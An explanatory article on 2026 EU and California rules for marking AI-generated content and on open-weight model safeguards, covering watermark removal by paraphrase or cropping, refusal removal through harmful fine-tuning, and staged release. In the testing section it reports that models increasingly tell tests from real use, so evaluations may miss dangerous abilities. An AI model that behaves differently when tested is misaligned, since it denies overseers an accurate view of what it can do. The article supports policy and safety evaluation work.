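In 2026 the European Union and California began requiring companies to mark AI-generated content in ways that are hard to undo. Neither law requires a model's refusals to survive retraining, so developers who publish weights largely decide for themselves how to plan for safeguards being removed.

### The EU's standard

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, pictures, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

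In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) defines robustness as the ability to identify marked content after both common alterations and adversarial attacks, which include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. But providers only have to use technology that is already available and accepted as good practice, which may not include the latest research, and they must keep up as good practice improves.

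The proof that strong watermarks are impossible therefore doesn't put every provider in breach. A provider probably couldn't keep using a mark that a free tool removes if competitors had adopted a sturdier one. If an attack defeats every available mark, though, the law may not require protection against it. The duty also excludes source code, so providers don't have to defend the code marks that ordinary obfuscators erase.

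### What the code of practice adds

Providers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) to show that they comply. It calls for most content to carry both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

Companies that sign the code commit to making their marks survive the ordinary edits it lists, as far as technically feasible. For images, these include compression, screenshots, cropping, resizing, and printing and scanning. For text, they include swapping words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back.

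Some of these edits already defeat current marks. A slight crop defeated the image mark that Francati and colleagues tested, and a single paraphrase made the mark undetectable in most of the texts in Milis and colleagues' experiment. A company that generates images can choose a mark that survives cropping better, but one that generates text has no obvious alternative and would have to rely on the exception for what isn't technically feasible.

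The code is less specific about deliberate attacks. Signatories must assess their marks against copying, removal, regeneration and modification, but they decide which threats are plausible. They must measure resistance by checking whether the detector can verify that a mark is intact. This test works for forged or altered marks, but a successful removal may leave nothing to verify.

The code also sets no maximum false positive rate, which makes it hard to compare companies' results. Suppose an edit leaves 70 green tokens in the 200-token passage from the earlier example, giving a score of about 3.3. A company that accepts a 5% false positive rate would report that the mark survived, while one using Kirchenbauer and colleagues' cutoff of 4 would report that it was lost.

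Signatories must offer a free public detector for content the public may see, although they can restrict a text detector to verified experts. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage query limits to make the detector less useful to attackers. They also let companies keep records of outputs for later matching, but not instead of marking them.

### California's standard

California's law covers pictures, video and audio, but not text. The original wording, in *California AI Transparency Act (2024)* from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, required a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. An amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. According to the text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must now also be extraordinarily difficult to tamper with. The amendment also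 extended the law from providers with more than a million monthly users to providers of any size.

The law doesn't specify who should find removal extraordinarily difficult. Someone with only a phone may be unable to remove a mark that the right software can remove in half a second. The findings at the start of SB 1000 refer to resilience against "common transformations", which suggests that legislators were thinking more of everyday edits than of attacks.

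They had reason to doubt that current marks would meet a stricter test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing in June, describes watermarks as relatively easy to strip with screenshots, compression or image editors. That is too sweeping for newer marks, since SynthID has survived screenshots. But the bill's author acknowledged in the analysis that some methods can't yet withstand adversarial attacks. Taken literally, "extraordinarily difficult" is a higher standard than most marks have met against such attacks. The exception for what isn't technically feasible brings the requirement closer to the EU's.

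The three experts who led the work on the EU's marking rules describe them as aligned with California's, in a statement quoted in the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). Text remains a large difference, since a chatbot company could comply with California's law without watermarking any of its answers.

### What the rules say about open weights

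The EU's marking duty has no general exemption for open-source systems, according to the law firm William Fry. It applies to whoever provides the finished system, while the developer of the underlying model is only encouraged to build the marking in. The code of practice requires most signatories to prohibit people from removing metadata marks, but for open-source releases it requires only a note in the documentation.

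California also regulates distribution. If a company learns that an identifiable licensee has modified its system so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to either end the licence or notify the licensee. The company has no duty to look for violations. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required disclosures, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

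The rule for websites could matter more than the wording about difficulty. Most people who want a stripped model download one that somebody else made, so removing such models from the main sites would make them harder to find. But the rule covers only systems that the site's operator knows about, and people could still share copies elsewhere. It also applies only to marking, so a site could go on hosting a language model whose refusals someone has removed.

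The EU's separate, voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to addressing built-in safeguards. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to make safeguards on their most capable models robust enough for the way they plan to release each model, including against adversarial pressure such as fine-tuning attacks. The code doesn't specify how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard should withstand.

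In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2026). Most such risk management was still voluntary as of February 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to legally require some practices.

### Testing a model with its safeguards gone

A developer who expects people to remove a safeguard can remove it first and test the model without it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained away the model's refusals and also tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges by writing and running code.

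They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with other models. It did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models but didn't substantially advance what such models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This kind of test doesn't depend on whether the refusals last, because it measures the harm the model could do without them. But it can underestimate that harm if the simulated attack is weaker than a real one. OpenAI had more computing power and expertise than most attackers, but attackers can keep working on the same weights for years with better methods. Developers who repeatedly compare new models with existing open-weight models can also miss a large increase in danger over ten releases, because each release could be only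 slightly more dangerous than the last.

The test is also rare. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation.

Testing is also becoming harder because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss dangerous abilities. Harmful fine-tuning could reduce this problem by rewarding the model for performing as well as it can, but it can't guarantee that tests will reveal all its abilities.

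### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay releasing the weights, which is irreversible. In a staged release, a small group of testers might use the model first, then the public might use it through the developer's servers, and only later could anyone download the weights. The developer watches for unexpected uses at each stage and, until the weights are out, can change the safeguards or cancel the release.

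One possible stage is a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer using this as a rehearsal for open release might choose not to restrict the training data, in order to see realistic misuse. Attackers would then have less reason to disguise their data. However, someone planning serious harm could wait until the model can be downloaded, so an uneventful trial is only weak evidence of safety.

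Other methods give people part of a model or a locked version of it:

- The developer can keep some layers on its own servers. For a language model, the user's computer must then contact the server for every token, which slows it down. Attackers can also easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.
- The developer can tie the model to particular secure hardware, but users would need that hardware.
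- The developer can release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while the larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion.

These methods can extend the trial period, but once the developer publishes the full weights, none of them offers any further protection.

### Who runs the test, and how

Developers' own tests tend to make defences look stronger than outsiders later find, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Casper and colleagues give the developers' claims in training examples (thousands or tens of thousands) but the best results from outside tests in training steps (several hundred). A step usually covers several examples. For example, at 32 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples.

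Repeating attacks on the same defence, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did, gives a clearer comparison. Developers who claim that a safeguard resists removal should report the number of steps, examples and tokens used in the attacks they tested, as well as the learning rate and cost. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Outside testers have been just as important for watermarks, as the music industry's public challenge showed. They also need to know how the defence works, or they may miss attacks like adding extra layers, which undoes SpecDef.

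A test at one setting can also mislead, as TAR's results at different learning rates showed. For watermarks, the equivalent of trying several learning rates is to vary the strength of each edit and report the worst result. Testers also have to state how much damage they allow, as TamperBench does.

The EU's code of practice for marking includes some of these lessons, requiring signatories to test under realistic conditions before release and regularly afterwards. But signatories may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, they don't have to involve outside experts, and the code sets no limit on how much an attack may damage the content. A regulator could receive a favourable report based on weak attacks and have little to compare it with.

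### What only a host can do

Some protections work only while the provider runs the model.

| Protection | While the provider runs the model | After people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | Check every request | Users can switch them off |
| Identity checks and account bans | Limit who can use the model | No account is needed |
| Monitoring for misuse | Can reveal patterns across many requests | The provider can't see how people use their copies |
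| Corrections and withdrawal | Reach every user | Old copies keep working |
| Limits on fine-tuning | Control the data and the number of steps | Users train as they like |
| Watermark applied as the model writes | Marks every answer | Users can skip it |

Jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning can also work on hosted models, so hosting alone doesn't make a model safe. But a host that discovers such an attack can block it for everyone, whereas once the weights are published, the developer can only warn people.

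### Should developers release weights they can't protect?

One argument for openly releasing a model's weights is that researchers can study its internal activity, repeat each other's experiments and adapt the model to needs that its developer has ignored. Casper and colleagues point to independent safety research made possible by the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Most of what researchers know about removing safeguards comes from models they could download. Open release also spreads control over AI more widely, which matters to people who worry about a few companies deciding how everyone else may use it.

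Withholding a model may also prevent little harm if attackers can already download a similar one.

The first argument against releasing model weights is that a release can't be reversed. The larger gpt-oss model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

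The risk also grows as models improve. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, people will soon be able to download models with similar abilities and none of the protections in the table.

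Much of the disagreement about releasing model weights is over what a release would let people do that they couldn't do already. If a model would be no more dangerous than its open-weight rivals even after harmful fine-tuning, the benefits can justify releasing it even though its refusals won't last. That argument fails for a model that would give many people their first access to a dangerous ability, because the harm from one successful misuse could outweigh the benefits of years of research. A developer deciding whether to host a model or release its weights should therefore give little weight to how often it refuses on release day, and much more to what it can do after a capable outsider has tried to make it dangerous.
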